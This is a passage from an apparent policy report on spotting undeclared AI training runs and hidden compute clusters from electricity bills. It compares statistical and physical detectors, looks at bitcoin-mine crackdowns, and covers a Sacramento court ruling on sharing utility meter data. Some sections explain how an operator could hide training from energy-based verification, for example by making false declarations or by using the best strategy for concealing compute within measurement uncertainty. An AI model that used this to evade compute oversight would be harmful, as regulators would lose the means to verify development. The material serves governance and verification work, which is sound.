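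However, the analyst has to choose the months in advance. If the test had covered a three-month window that began two months too early, it would have included one busy month and two quiet ones. The rise of 0.63 and the two falls of 0.31 would almost cancel, and Z would drop to 0.06. Testing every possible window would solve this, but each additional test raises the threshold needed to keep false positives down.

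A short billing history is also a problem. The university had five years of bills, but xAI's Memphis cluster will not have five years' worth at its July 2024 size until 2029. A jump as large as A's would show up against a shorter record, but one past year is too little. An account's average profile would then be that year's profile, so every departure from the average would be zero and the analyst could not estimate normal variation. With two past years, the group needs at least 12 accounts for the covariance matrix Σ to have an inverse, which the formula for Z requires.

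The record would also be misleading for a site like C, whose load climbs steadily in the first year. When the load levels off in the second year, the test would treat that flat year as the anomaly. If B has always run at 70 MW, its load matches its record, so it passes this test too.

### Who counts as a data centre's peer

The example assumed a reasonably large group of steady data centres, which a real utility may not have. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount. The number must have grown since, but any one utility may still supply only ten or so. In a group of ten, each quartile depends on two or three accounts, so a single company moving its servers could shift the fences for every account.

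The utility could widen the group to other customers that use power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten list large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. These might be comparable to a small data centre, but they are unlikely to draw 70 MW. Most of the other customers that size are heavy industry, and there are few of them. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could host a 3.3 MW cluster without it exceeding a fifth of their load, which implies an average load of at least 16 MW per site. About fifty industrial sites average 150 MW or more, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories.

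Other steel mills are the right comparison for an account labelled as a steel mill, even though they are a poor guide to how a data centre should behave. An investigator looking for a hidden facility can therefore take the peer group from the account's label and compare levels directly, without converting them to shares. A 70 MW draw is so unusual for a warehouse that a statistical test is hardly needed. For smaller accounts, the load factor helps, because most businesses use much less power at night. Parshall found that only 6 of 796 measured buildings averaging more than 50 kW had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, so a cluster of chips running all day and night would stand out among them.

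A high load factor and a high level of consumption are both ordinary among known data centres. Parshall leaves declared sites to a separate inspection regime. An investigator who still wanted to compare them could group them by whether they answer users' questions (a job known as inference) or train models, but the information for grouping them comes from the operators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of rule-enforcing mechanisms built into AI hardware, gives the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training while using all of it for one large training run. B could enter the inference group by making such a claim, and it would look normal there because its monthly bills are as flat as those of the other sites.

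Clustering accounts by their consumption, as the Connecticut researchers did when no group was available, would avoid relying on what the operator says. But it would also group B with other accounts that have large, flat consumption, and some of those might be training too.

A large AI site's closest peers are quite likely to be training models too. Erben and colleagues point out that developers can spread inference over smaller sites, whereas training benefits from having everything in one place, so they expect the biggest clusters to do mainly training.

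Tukey's fences still work with a few such accounts, but not once more than a quarter of the group is training in the same month. Suppose that 6 of 20 accounts each have a run like A's that month, and the other 14 stay at 0.083. The upper quartile rises to 0.146 and even the moderate upper fence rises to 0.31, so the detector flags none of the six.

Growing sites can weaken the detector even more. If half the group is filling up as C did, the moderate upper fence for the twelfth month rises to 0.34. Three equally busy months can each have at most a third of the year's total, so the detector would miss any three-month run ending in that month, however large.

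A utility could fix some of these problems by comparing new sites only with others that have been connected for the same number of months, or by judging C against the growth schedule in its connection agreement. It could also leave out the peers that have changed most, as Weston and colleagues did with card accounts. None of these steps helps with a group in which training is normal. A more promising idea is to compare AI data centres by electricity per chip, just as the university divided gas by floor area to make apartments comparable. The utility doesn't know how many chips a customer has, but a regulator could ask the customer.

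### Metered energy against declared work

A regulator that knows how many chips a data centre has, and of what type, can predict how much electricity it should use. This detector is also model-based, but its model is physical, so it needs neither past bills nor peers, and it is the only detector here that suits C. Suppose C's operator reports 20,000 H100s in the sixth month. At 1.3 kW each, they should draw 26 MW, but the bill shows 35 MW. The unexplained 9 MW would run about 6,900 more chips.

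The same approach works for a declared training run. Suppose that A's developer admits to the three-month run but declares only 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that should take about 55,500 MWh. A used 151,200 MWh in those months, and its ordinary work at 30 MW accounts for 64,800 of them. The gap is

151,200 − 64,800 − 55,500 ≈ 31,000 MWh

which is enough for another 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. On its own, that would be more than three times the EU threshold.

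Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, proposed converting a site's energy into FLOP in this way, and warned that coarse measurements might reveal only large violations. The run's metered energy is 31,000 MWh above the prediction, or 1.56 times the predicted amount. That is within the twofold difference between honest estimates that Erben and colleagues warn of. To reach their tenfold standard for an implausible mismatch, the run would have had to use 555,000 MWh, more than A uses in a year.

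There are several innocent ways to explain the gap:

| Possible explanation | Extra energy it would account for |
|---|---|
| The true total is 30% above the declared one | 16,700 MWh |
| The chips perform 1.5 operations for every one declared | 27,800 MWh |
| Utilisation is 30%, not 40% | 18,500 MWh |
| Each chip draws 1.6 kW, not 1.3 kW | 12,800 MWh |

Any two of these together would close the gap. A utilisation of 26%, which is well within the usual range, would close it by itself.

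The first two come from the rules on what to declare. The European Commission's guidelines accept an estimate with an error of up to 30%. They also let developers leave out the computing they spend on testing a model, on failed experiments and on recomputation, although all of it uses electricity. Chips often recompute intermediate results that they discarded to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

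*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) separates the operations a model needs from those the hardware carries out. The distinction matters for the second and third rows of the table. If the 40% utilisation counts only the operations the model needs, recomputation has already lowered it, and allowing for recomputation again would count the same electricity twice. One option in the paper is to limit how many operations the hardware may perform for each one the model needs. A limit of 1.2, for example, would mean that recomputation could explain only 11,100 MWh of A's gap.

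The power per chip at the meter depends partly on the building, because cooling and other losses add to what the servers draw. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, found that even demanding training jobs drew on average no more than 76% of the 10.2 kW at which Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s. That is 0.97 kW per chip. Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, uses an average overhead of 14% for specialised AI data centres in 2023, which would give 1.1 kW at the meter. Parshall assumes 60% for small clusters with ordinary air conditioning, which gives the 1.6 kW in the table. Across this range, A's declared run would use between 47,000 and 68,000 MWh.

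The errors can also hide undeclared computation. If A's chips achieved 50% utilisation, the declared run needed less electricity than the investigator predicted, and the unexplained part would be 42,000 MWh, enough for 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at that efficiency. The three bills are therefore consistent with both an honest declaration and one that leaves out almost half the work.

Better information would narrow this uncertainty considerably. Newkirk and colleagues measured an eight-chip server at Brookhaven National Laboratory during training, added published readings from a commercial cluster, and fitted a model that predicts a server's power from the number of operations it performs. The average error was 11.4%, compared with 27% to 37% for predictions based on the manufacturer's rating. On A's declared run, an error of 11.4% is about 6,300 MWh, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.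 To get that close, the investigator would need the operator's records of how the chips were working and the building's cooling overhead. The measurements also came from people who had no reason to mislead, which may not be true of an operator hiding a training run.

A developer who wants to hide work can make use of the remaining uncertainty. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, consider an inspector who trusts the meter and knows how much work the operator declared. Hidden work can only add to the energy, so the inspector raises the alarm only if the total is more than honest work could possibly have used. The operator's best plan is to do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide is

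(uncertainty in declared work's energy + uncertainty in overheads) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

as long as the chips have enough spare time to do it. More declared work gives more cover but leaves less spare time, so hiding is easiest on a machine that is only partly busy.

The uncertainty is large. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's whole capacity for the period could go undetected from an energy total alone. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. This worst case may be unreachable, but in tests they hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. Extra checks and assumptions lowered the limit to 0.059, though one of them requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet verify.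 The researchers did not extend the result from one chip to a whole site, but if 0.059 applied to a site like B with H100s, almost 10^26 FLOP a year could still be hidden.

The physical model is much more useful against a developer who declares nothing. All 86,400 MWh of A's extra consumption then need an explanation. Even at 20% utilisation, that is enough electricity for 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so no plausible error brings the figure below the threshold. The operator would have to tell the regulator what else the chips were doing.

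But the operator may have an explanation, such as a large new customer for inference. The subtraction also relies on A's ordinary work staying at 30 MW. If the operator had moved 10 MW of that work to another site for the three months, the run could have used that power for about 2.4 × 10^25 more FLOP without changing the bill.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version, called compute accounting, that deals with both problems. The operator lists everything the chips did, inspectors check the list by re-running parts of it, and the two sides compare the verified total with the most the chips could have done. If the remaining capacity is too small for a forbidden run, the site passes. This could also settle B's case, but the evidence comes mainly from access to the work itself, and the electricity bill adds little.

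The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which gives a regulator a starting point. But a developer who does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. Comparing that estimate with the declared compute would only check the developer's figure against itself. The regulator needs the meter reading and the account it belongs to.

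### Which detector for which question

The sensible way to find a hidden facility is the crudest method, which compares a customer's consumption in megawatts with what customers of the stated type normally use. Shares are unsuitable for this.

Shares are more useful for an undeclared run that comes and goes inside an established data centre. In that case, the fences take almost no computation and would have flagged A. The test against an account's own past is worth adding if the records go back far enough and the analyst drops the 1.5 cut-off and tries every window. A flag from either test justifies only a question to the operator, and it comes after the year has ended, when the run may be long over.

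Only the physical model is relevant to checking a declared figure. It could expose a developer who reported a tenth of a run, but it would probably miss one who reported two-thirds, as A's developer did.

None of the three detectors can deal with B on monthly bills alone, since a year of training and a year of inference can produce the same twelve numbers. Training and inference differ in how their power use varies from second to second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, on simulated data-centre power, the two can be told apart with a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

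## Hunting illegal bitcoin mines through electricity use

Several governments and utilities have spent years looking for illegal bitcoin mines, which use electricity much as a hidden AI cluster would. A bitcoin mine is a set of specialised computers that guess at a numerical puzzle, and whoever solves it first earns new bitcoin. Figures that Parshall cites for machines seized in Iran work out to about 3.3 kW each, about the same as two or three H100s with their cooling. Miners, like AI developers, want their machines busy all the time, so a mine's consumption is high and steady.

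Mines differ from AI clusters in what they spend money on. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) names electricity as a mine's main operating cost in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). Miners therefore look for the cheapest power they can get, which often comes at a subsidised household tariff or through a cable that bypasses the meter. Most of the successful searches depended on miners using one of these two sources.

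### Too much electricity for a house

Kuwait made mining itself illegal in 2023, so miners there break the law even if they pay their electricity bills. In 2025 the authorities suspected more than 1,000 sites of mining and began raiding homes. According to The Times Kuwait's *MEW cuts power supply to crypto mining homes, amid legal crackdown*, officials compared smart-meter data with typical household consumption, and the electricity ministry cut off a home once they had confirmed mining there. This method compares a home's level of consumption with that of its peers, without converting it into shares.

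The mines' electricity use was far above any sensible detection threshold. Engadget's *Kuwait cracks down on crypto miners to cut down on electricity usage* reports that around 100 homes used for mining in Al-Wafrah, in southern Kuwait, often used up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. Twenty average American homes draw about 24 kW, enough to run 18 H100s. An AI developer would need about 175 houses, each drawing 24 kW, to complete a training run at the EU compute threshold in 90 days.

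AGBI's *Kuwait cuts off crypto mining to save power* (2025) reports that police detained nearly 30 people and seized 50 homes, and that electricity use in Al-Wafrah then fell by 55%. Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) gives the fall as 60%. This drop is the best evidence from any of the campaigns that the mines were real and large, especially as demand in Kuwait normally rises at that time of year. It is weaker evidence that the flags were accurate, because unflagged miners may also have switched off when the raids began, and a few innocent households on the list would hardly have changed the total.

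Miners in the Russian region of Irkutsk committed a different offence by running a business on a household tariff. Parshall cites a deputy energy minister who said in 2022 that engineers looked for growth in consumption and a change in the load profile. They became suspicious when one flat used more than 30–40% of its building's electricity. An inspector then visited, and the retailer either rebilled the customer at the business rate or sued. In one case, a cottage had used up to 90,000 kWh in a month, 20 times the local average. The court accepted the usage statistics and a site inspection as sufficient proof.

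The regional electricity retailer found more than 1,000 such cases in 2021. By August 2025, it suspected more than 8,000 mining points and thought the true number was significantly higher. It did not explain how it had counted them.

Chelan County in Washington State is a more useful comparison because most of its miners paid for their power. They had installed heavy loads, sometimes in homes, without approval from the county's public utility. The utility looked for them partly by watching for large, sustained jumps in electricity use. By March 2018, it had identified 28 unauthorised operations and shut down 19. It could treat the miners as power thieves because their commercial loads should have been billed at a higher rate, and it could also charge them for wear on its equipment.

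### Electricity that no meter bills

Mining is legal in Malaysia for operators who register and meet other rules, according to an AFP report in The Standard. The authorities mainly look for stolen electricity. Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the national utility, identified 13,827 premises using electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025 and put its losses at RM4.57 billion (about $1.1 billion), according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss...* (2025). TNB keeps a database of owners and tenants it suspects, uses smart meters to detect tampering, and has tested meters on the transformers that supply local streets.

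A transformer meter exposes theft by simple subtraction:

unbilled energy = transformer's total − sum of customers' meters − losses in the wires

Suppose a transformer supplies 100 homes that average 1.2 kW each, and 4% of the energy is lost as heat. A mine of ten machines then starts up in one of the homes, adding 23,760 kWh over a 30-day month. The table leaves out the extra heat from the larger current.

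| | Transformer's total | Customers' meters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mine | 90,000 kWh | 86,400 kWh | 3,600 kWh (4%) |
| Mine bypasses its meter | 113,760 kWh | 86,400 kWh | 27,360 kWh (24%) |
| Mine pays for its power | 113,760 kWh | 110,160 kWh | 3,600 kWh (3%) |

Subtracting the electricity billed from the electricity supplied makes a mine that steals power obvious, but it can't detect one that pays. The paying mine's consumption is included in both totals and cancels out, however strange its load looks. It even slightly lowers the percentage loss.

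The method also gets weaker as the group of customers gets larger. Parshall cites a patent from China's State Grid that describes a monthly loss of up to 7% as acceptable for the area behind one transformer. The 23,760 kWh stolen in the example would stay under that limit if the transformer served more than about 820 homes. The utility also has to estimate the losses in the wires. In a British study that used real meter readings on modelled networks, estimates from half-hourly data were too low by up to 1% of the energy supplied. An error of 1% is barely more than 1 kW for the 100 homes, but 300 kW, or about 90 mining machines, for a substation carrying 30 MW.

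BC Hydro, the public utility in British Columbia, used the method to find cannabis growers who stole power for their lamps. By December 2015, it had 9,116 measuring points on 1,482 feeders, the lines that leave a substation, with about 1,300 customer meters on each feeder. A discrepancy narrowed the search only to a section of line, and field crews still had to find the building. BC Hydro credits its smart-meter programme with cutting theft by more than 80%. But theft had been falling since 2012 and the feeder comparison started in 2015, so most of the drop was probably due to the customers' own meters and the analysis of their data.

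In May 2026, Rosseti Centre (2026), part of the Russian state-controlled grid group Rosseti, reported a mine of 42 machines in an abandoned building in the Bryansk region. Inspectors found it while checking places with high energy losses. The mine had used almost 226,000 kWh of unmetered electricity. At 3.3 kW per machine, that is about ten weeks of continuous running. An AI developer who went undetected for that long would have been most of the way through a 90-day training run. Parshall cites a Russian press report that finding a mine usually takes from several weeks to several months.

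It isn't clear how many of Malaysia's mines TNB found through its meters. The energy minister says in *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (The Star, 2025) that TNB tracks demand spikes and checks for tampering. But *Cops seize 61 bitcoin machines, uncover electricity theft at nine locations* (The Star, 2025) reports that TNB's technical team and the police raided nine sites in the Manjung district after complaints of theft.

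The financial figures also suggest that smart meters played a limited part in finding mines. Bernama, the national news agency, reports that 5.56 million smart meters led to 5,133 cases from 2021 to 2025, with losses of RM41 million. TNB's press clipping *Meter pintar kesan 5,133 kes curi elektrik, kerugian RM41 juta* credits transformer meters with some of these cases. The losses average about RM8,000 per case across all kinds of theft, compared with around RM355,000 for each of the premises in TNB's mining count. Smart meters may catch thieves before the losses build up, but it seems more likely that most of the big mines were found in other ways.

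### The shape of the load

Russia also has the detection campaign that sounds most like what an AI regulator might want. MTS, a mobile phone company, sells EnergyTool, a system that looks for anomalies in smart-meter data, and Rosseti has agreed to work with MTS on using it. Parshall cites MTS's claim that several hundred illegal farms have been found since the start of 2024, with 15% more in 2025 than in 2024. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the system maps suspect addresses so that inspectors can go straight to them.

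Neither MTS nor Rosseti says which features EnergyTool uses. The only sign of theft that ForkLog mentions is a meter with understated readings, which is unrelated to the pattern of computing. A flat load may well help EnergyTool pick out mines, but nobody has published evidence that it does. ForkLog's *Mining farm in Murmansk region hits Rosseti for 7 million rubles* reports that, elsewhere in Russia, a sharp rise in consumption prompted the check that uncovered a mine in a former greenhouse complex. Even monthly bills could show such a change in the level of consumption.

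Some large mines were found without data analysis. In Makhachkala, in southern Russia, police and the local grid company searched a garage under an apartment block because residents had complained about voltage surges. They found 620 machines wired to bypass the meters. At 3.3 kW each, the machines would have drawn about 2 MW, roughly half the power needed for the 90-day run at the EU threshold. In Buryatia, workers on a routine inspection of a power line found a lorry containing 95 machines and a transformer.

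### Mines that gave themselves away online

In September 2021, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, told local officials to analyse abnormal power use and inspect large data-centre customers on site. It also banned small hydroelectric plants from supplying mines directly and put a surcharge of 0.30 yuan per kWh on mining. In June 2021, Sichuan province had already told local governments to shut down 26 projects that the grid company had flagged. The published notice doesn't explain how the company identified them.

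The best-documented result came from internet traffic. Miners usually join a pool, an online service that combines their machines' guesses and shares the rewards, and each machine has to communicate regularly with it. Jiangsu province traced about 4,500 internet addresses this way, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021). Investigators could then link an address to a building and its electricity account. Together the mines used about 260,000 kWh a day, or roughly 0.01% of the province's demand.

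That is an average of 10.8 MW, enough to power two training runs at the EU threshold over 90 days. The average load at each of the 4,500 addresses was only 2.4 kW. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, including universities, whose ordinary consumption could easily have hidden a load that small.

In one district of Dagestan, Russia, the local grid company cut off internet access in two villages without warning. The electricity load fell by 3.2 MW, which the company took to be about 900 mining machines. Rosseti has since begun working with mobile operators to look for mining in network traffic, according to www1.ru's *Mobile Operators to Help Rosseti Identify Illegal Miners* (2025).

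These methods would work much less well against AI. A training run inside one building does not connect to a public pool, and once the data are in place it can continue with the outside connection cut. A run spread over several sites would have to exchange updates between them, but it could do so over private or encrypted links. Investigators would need to know what that traffic looks like to recognise it.

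### Innocent customers and missed mines

None of these campaigns has published the figures needed to judge a detector: how many accounts it examined, how many it flagged, how many of those were innocent and how many mines it missed. Even the headline totals are ambiguous. The Star reports that TNB had "uncovered" 14,489 premises in Malaysia by November 2025, but Free Malaysia Today's *RM5.14bil losses for TNB due to power theft* (2025) reports that TNB inspected them in 91 special operations. If Free Malaysia Today is right, an unknown number may have contained no mine. The authorities opened only 77 investigation papers, although one paper could cover many premises.

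Malaysia has seized over 75,000 crypto mining machines and arrested 629 people since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). At 3.3 kW each, those machines would draw about 250 MW if they all ran at once, roughly sixty times the power of the 90-day run.

Some flags identified the right building, but the account holder was not responsible. In 85 Malaysian cases, somebody had misused the account holder's identity, and the government neither prosecuted the account holders nor made them pay. Landlords can also be blamed for what their tenants do. The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) reports that the minister told parliament some innocent people faced arrears of up to hundreds of thousands of ringgit. The same could happen to a company that rents out data-centre space, because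 the account is in its name while a tenant runs the chips.

Court results from Irkutsk give a rough idea of how often suspicions are correct. In the five years to August 2023, the electricity retailer filed 1,491 suits and won 855 (57%). Some of the others may still have been pending. The retailer presumably sued only where its evidence was good, so the success rate for everyone it suspected could be lower.

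For comparison, Parshall collected results from inspections for ordinary electricity theft, and the success rates vary widely. Endesa found 71,000 cases in about 428,000 inspections in Spain in 2024, or 17%. CenterPoint, in Texas, confirms theft in 50% to 60% of its field visits.

When mines are rare, even a highly accurate detection method can be wrong about most of the homes it flags. Researchers at South Ural State University reported 98% accuracy for a method tested on household data from nine Russian cities, according to www1.ru (2025). If 100 of a city's 100,000 homes contained mines, and the method correctly classified 98% of the homes with mines and 98% of those without, only about one in 21 flagged homes would contain a mine. A method that flagged no homes would be 99.9% accurate in the same city.

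Estimates suggest that the campaigns missed a lot of mining. Iran seized 240,000 machines in three years, but an official at its state grid company thought that about 700,000 were still running. If so, the authorities had caught roughly a quarter. Data that Cambridge University researchers collect from mining pools showed almost no mining in China in August 2021, then 22.3% of the world total in September. The researchers took this as a sign of significant underground mining, since nobody could plausibly have rebuilt an industry of that size in a month.

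Malaysia's loss figure also covers only premises that inspectors found, as Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri of the University of Malaya points out in DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025). It is therefore probably a lower bound.

### How the United States counted 137 mines

EIA had trouble finding mines in the United States, even though mining is legal in most of the country and many of the companies advertise what they do. In February 2024 it published a list of 137 mining sites. It compiled the list from trade publications, company reports, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' replies to members of Congress who had asked about their electricity use.

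EIA, the national energy statistics agency, could determine the maximum power of 101 of the sites, which totaled 10,275 MW. It had both a location and a capacity for just 52. The 101 sites average about 100 MW each, more than the 42 MW that a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs on H100s. Most of the operators were not hiding, but EIA still had to search the news to find them.

The regular statistics of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) do not list individual customers, and they group miners with shops and offices in the commercial class. EIA says that mines range from single workstations to huge data centres, that they move in search of cheaper power, and that information on how much power a known site uses is often missing. Its records did show a sharp rise in generation from 2021 at five small power plants with mines attached, but EIA had relied on press articles and company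 reports to link the plants to mining.

To check its list, EIA assumed that the sites ran at 80% of capacity, which gives about 70 TWh a year. That falls within the 25 to 91 TWh it had estimated from worldwide bitcoin data, but this range is far too wide to show whether the list was complete. EIA could have missed fifty sites of average size, and the total would still fall within the range if the mines ran at a somewhat lower rate.

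EIA had planned to replace the list with a compulsory monthly survey. It withdrew the survey on 1 March 2024 while negotiating with mining companies that had taken legal action, and by April 2026 it had not tried again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026).

### Why a paying industrial customer is harder to find

The campaigns show that utilities can use electricity data to find computers, sometimes in groups as small as a few dozen machines. An AI developer who hid a cluster in ordinary houses would run a serious risk of being found the same way. Russia's household connections go up to 150 kW, so the 4.2 MW run would need 28 of them at full power, each using over a hundred times as much electricity as an average American home.

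A developer is more likely to use an industrial site, where a run is much harder to detect. In a factory that already draws 20 MW, the same run adds 21%. New machinery or a second shift could cause the same increase, and the factory has no similar neighbours in the same building to compare it with. If the site pays for its power, the transformer comparison won't reveal the run either.

The developer also has little reason to steal electricity. An H100 drawing 1.3 kW uses about 11,400 kWh a year, which costs around $900 at 8 cents per kWh. The chip sold for $25,000 or more, so theft would save little by comparison and would risk an inspection.

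A utility also has less motive to look for AI training than for illegal mining. TNB and Rosseti were losing money to miners, and the Irkutsk retailer was selling them power too cheaply, but a utility wants to keep a customer that signs a large contract and pays on time. Parshall concludes that a paying cluster on a commercial account would be found only if a regulator asked for the search. The Chelan County case suggests that requiring approval for dense computing loads could create a reason to look, because connecting one without permission would then be an offence whatever the computers were doing.

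Even that would not catch a customer who already had approval. Some former mines now house AI chips, and a site that switched from mining to training could keep the same contract and have similar monthly bills. The closest any of these campaigns came to finding forbidden computing behind a legitimate customer's meter was at public institutions in Jiangsu, where investigators traced the machines through internet traffic.

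## Sacramento's search of household meters, and the law on customer privacy

A regulator would need a legal right to see electricity accounts before searching them for hidden AI clusters. Reports on the bitcoin campaigns barely mention this, but a court in Sacramento, California, ruled on access to household accounts in 2025. For about ten years, police there had searched the records of the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a publicly owned utility with 650,000 customers, for signs of illegal cannabis farms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued SMUD and the city in 2022 on behalf of a local Asian American organisation and, eventually, two residents. The lawsuit revealed far more detail than any of the mining campaigns has published.

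### A usage threshold and a lighting schedule

California lets adults grow up to six cannabis plants at home, but the police were looking for houses full of them. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025) argues that such houses are prone to fires, often contain mould and pesticides, and attract robbers. The harm may already have happened by the time a neighbour complains, so in about 2014 a police captain arranged with SMUD to look for these houses without waiting for complaints.

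By July 2023, a civilian police employee was asking SMUD roughly every three months for a list of all customers in certain postal areas who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month. The employee removed addresses outside the city and sent the list back. SMUD then looked for homes whose electricity use followed a 12-hour or 18-hour cycle, because growers usually light young plants for 18 hours a day and mature ones for 12. The police received the names, addresses and monthly totals for the homes that met both conditions, but not their hourly readings.

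The second step eliminated most of the addresses that reached it. EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence*, in which EFF and the city agreed on a summary of the requests, lists 2,619 addresses in SMUD's first reply of September 2020. The police employee cut these to 970, and SMUD's final list had 76. In October 2023, the pattern check reduced about 4,800 homes to four. High monthly use alone was clearly a poor sign of a cannabis farm. Computers that run day and night would fit neither lighting schedule, but an investigator could replace the second step with a test for a high load factor, as Parshall suggests.

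The threshold for the first step fell several times:

| Sacramento police first asked for this level | Monthly use | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | 7,000 kWh | 9.7 kW |
| April 2015 | 5,000 kWh | 6.9 kW |
| April 2017 | 4,000 kWh | 5.6 kW |
| January 2019 | 3,000 kWh | 4.2 kW |
| 2022 | 2,800 kWh | 3.9 kW |

The city explained that growers were using more efficient equipment to avoid detection. A threshold for AI would also have to fall, because newer chips need less electricity for the same training.

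Each reduction in the threshold also captures more ordinary households. The final threshold is about three times what an average American home uses, or enough to run three H100s. According to EFF, one SMUD analyst admitted using 3,500 kWh in a month. In April 2019, an analyst sent the police four addresses from one postal area and described them as "scraping the bottom of the barrel".

### 575 warrants and 33,000 tips

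Between 2018 and 2023, the city's police obtained 575 search warrants in cases that began with SMUD's data. The city's expert found that 97% of them led officers to an illegal cannabis farm. That success rate is far higher than the rate for inspections for electricity theft, but it measures the whole investigation, not the meter data alone. Officers looked at the house from outside and gathered other evidence before asking for a warrant, and a judge then had to agree that they had probable cause.

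The City of Sacramento does not report how many households on the final lists turned out to be innocent. EFF counts more than 33,000 tips about high-usage households, but dividing 575 by that number would be unfair to the police because the tips cover a longer period, went to several police forces and could include the same home many times. The count probably also includes some of the long lists from the first step.

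Customers who used between 2,800 and 8,000 kWh usually received a warning letter first, with 30 days to correct any violation. If they did not reply, the police generally asked SMUD for newer figures before investigating further. A regulator could also start by writing to data-centre operators, preferably without accusing them of a violation. A letter takes little effort and gives an innocent customer a chance to explain.

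The residents' lawyers gave examples of flagged homes with ordinary explanations, such as electric heating, air conditioning, Christmas lights or a heated swimming pool. One customer was mining cryptocurrency, which would have been an offence in Kuwait.

Alfonso Nguyen, one of the residents who sued, is a college counsellor with a spinal cord injury. He charges an electric wheelchair at home and has to run heat pumps or air conditioning almost constantly because his body cannot regulate its temperature properly. *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen in Support of Petition for Writ of Mandate* (Nguyen, 2025) describes two visits by county sheriff's deputies. In May 2020, they told him that SMUD had reported his high electricity use and accused him of growing cannabis. When he refused to let them in without a warrant, one put a hand over his holstered gun and threatened to come back and arrest him.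 A few years earlier, deputies had pushed past him and searched the house without a warrant, but found nothing.

SMUD denied giving his data to the sheriff's office, then admitted it a few days later. The sheriff's office was not part of the lawsuit. The warning letters and other precautions that the city describes were used by the city police, so they did not protect customers whose data SMUD gave to another agency.

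### The evidence of ethnic targeting

According to EFF's *Writ of Mandate and Complaint* (2022), 86% of the penalties in the two years before September 2019 went to owners with recognisably Asian names. The city issued nearly $100 million in fines over two years. EFF also alleges that a SMUD analyst avoided searching a mostly white neighbourhood, and that a police official removed the non-Asian names from a list before passing it on for investigation. One analyst's reason for suspecting a home was "4k, Asian". The police sent their letters only in English and Chinese.

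SMUD disputes most of this. In its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), SMUD says that the emails began with a tip describing the suspects as Asian, and that it had no control over how the police narrowed their lists. It also questions whether a text message in the evidence is genuine. In a later dispute over costs, SMUD (2026) called the discrimination theory "strained".

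The 86% figure does not prove that the meter rule was biased, because the court papers do not show what share of growers, or of homes above the threshold, were Asian. Meter readings contain no information about ethnicity, but at least one SMUD analyst also looked at other data. In the emails that SMUD defends, the analyst remarked that several Asian people had been linked to an address through Experian, a credit-reporting company.

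The court did not settle the question, because the two claims it decided were about unreasonable searches and the confidentiality of customer data. A search of business accounts could raise a similar problem if officials singled out firms from particular countries. The city's police employee later removed customers' names before officers saw the final list. This was sensible, but it would work better if the utility removed names before anyone chose which accounts to examine.

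### Why the court stopped the lists

California's Public Utilities Code forbids publicly owned utilities from sharing a customer's electricity data without consent, with a few exceptions, including one for disclosures that another law requires. The state's public-records law requires utilities to give customers' names, addresses and usage to the police when a request relates to "an ongoing investigation". The case depended mainly on the meaning of that phrase.

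In EFF's *First Amended Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* (2022), the residents' lawyers argued that the police did not suspect any particular home when they asked for the records of a whole postal area. The city replied that it was continuously investigating one specific offence. It argued that the exception would be pointless if the police needed probable cause before asking, because they could then get a court order. It added that the legislature could have required reasonable suspicion but had not.

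These points are fair, but the law's history weakens them. As the city acknowledged, an earlier version of the bill would have given the police the data whenever they asked, and legislators then added the requirement for an ongoing investigation. If a general wish to catch growers met that requirement, adding it would have made almost no difference.

SMUD argued that it had to provide the data because the law says utilities "shall" do so, and the police had certified that each request was part of an investigation. However, SMUD had written the request form itself, with that certification already printed on it.

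In November 2025, Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled against SMUD. The ruling, as quoted by EFF, describes regular requests covering all customers in many postal areas, made without any report or other evidence of a crime. The judge decided that this was not an ongoing investigation. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) is fairly narrow, finding a violation where the police used SMUD's pre-printed form and asked for whole postal areas on a regular cycle.

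The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders SMUD to stop giving the police such lists unless there is an ongoing investigation. The writ does not stop the police from asking about a particular house they already have reason to suspect. The court denied the claims against the city, which had argued that the confidentiality law restricts only the utility. The immediate effect may be small, because the city's police had not made a request since November 2024.

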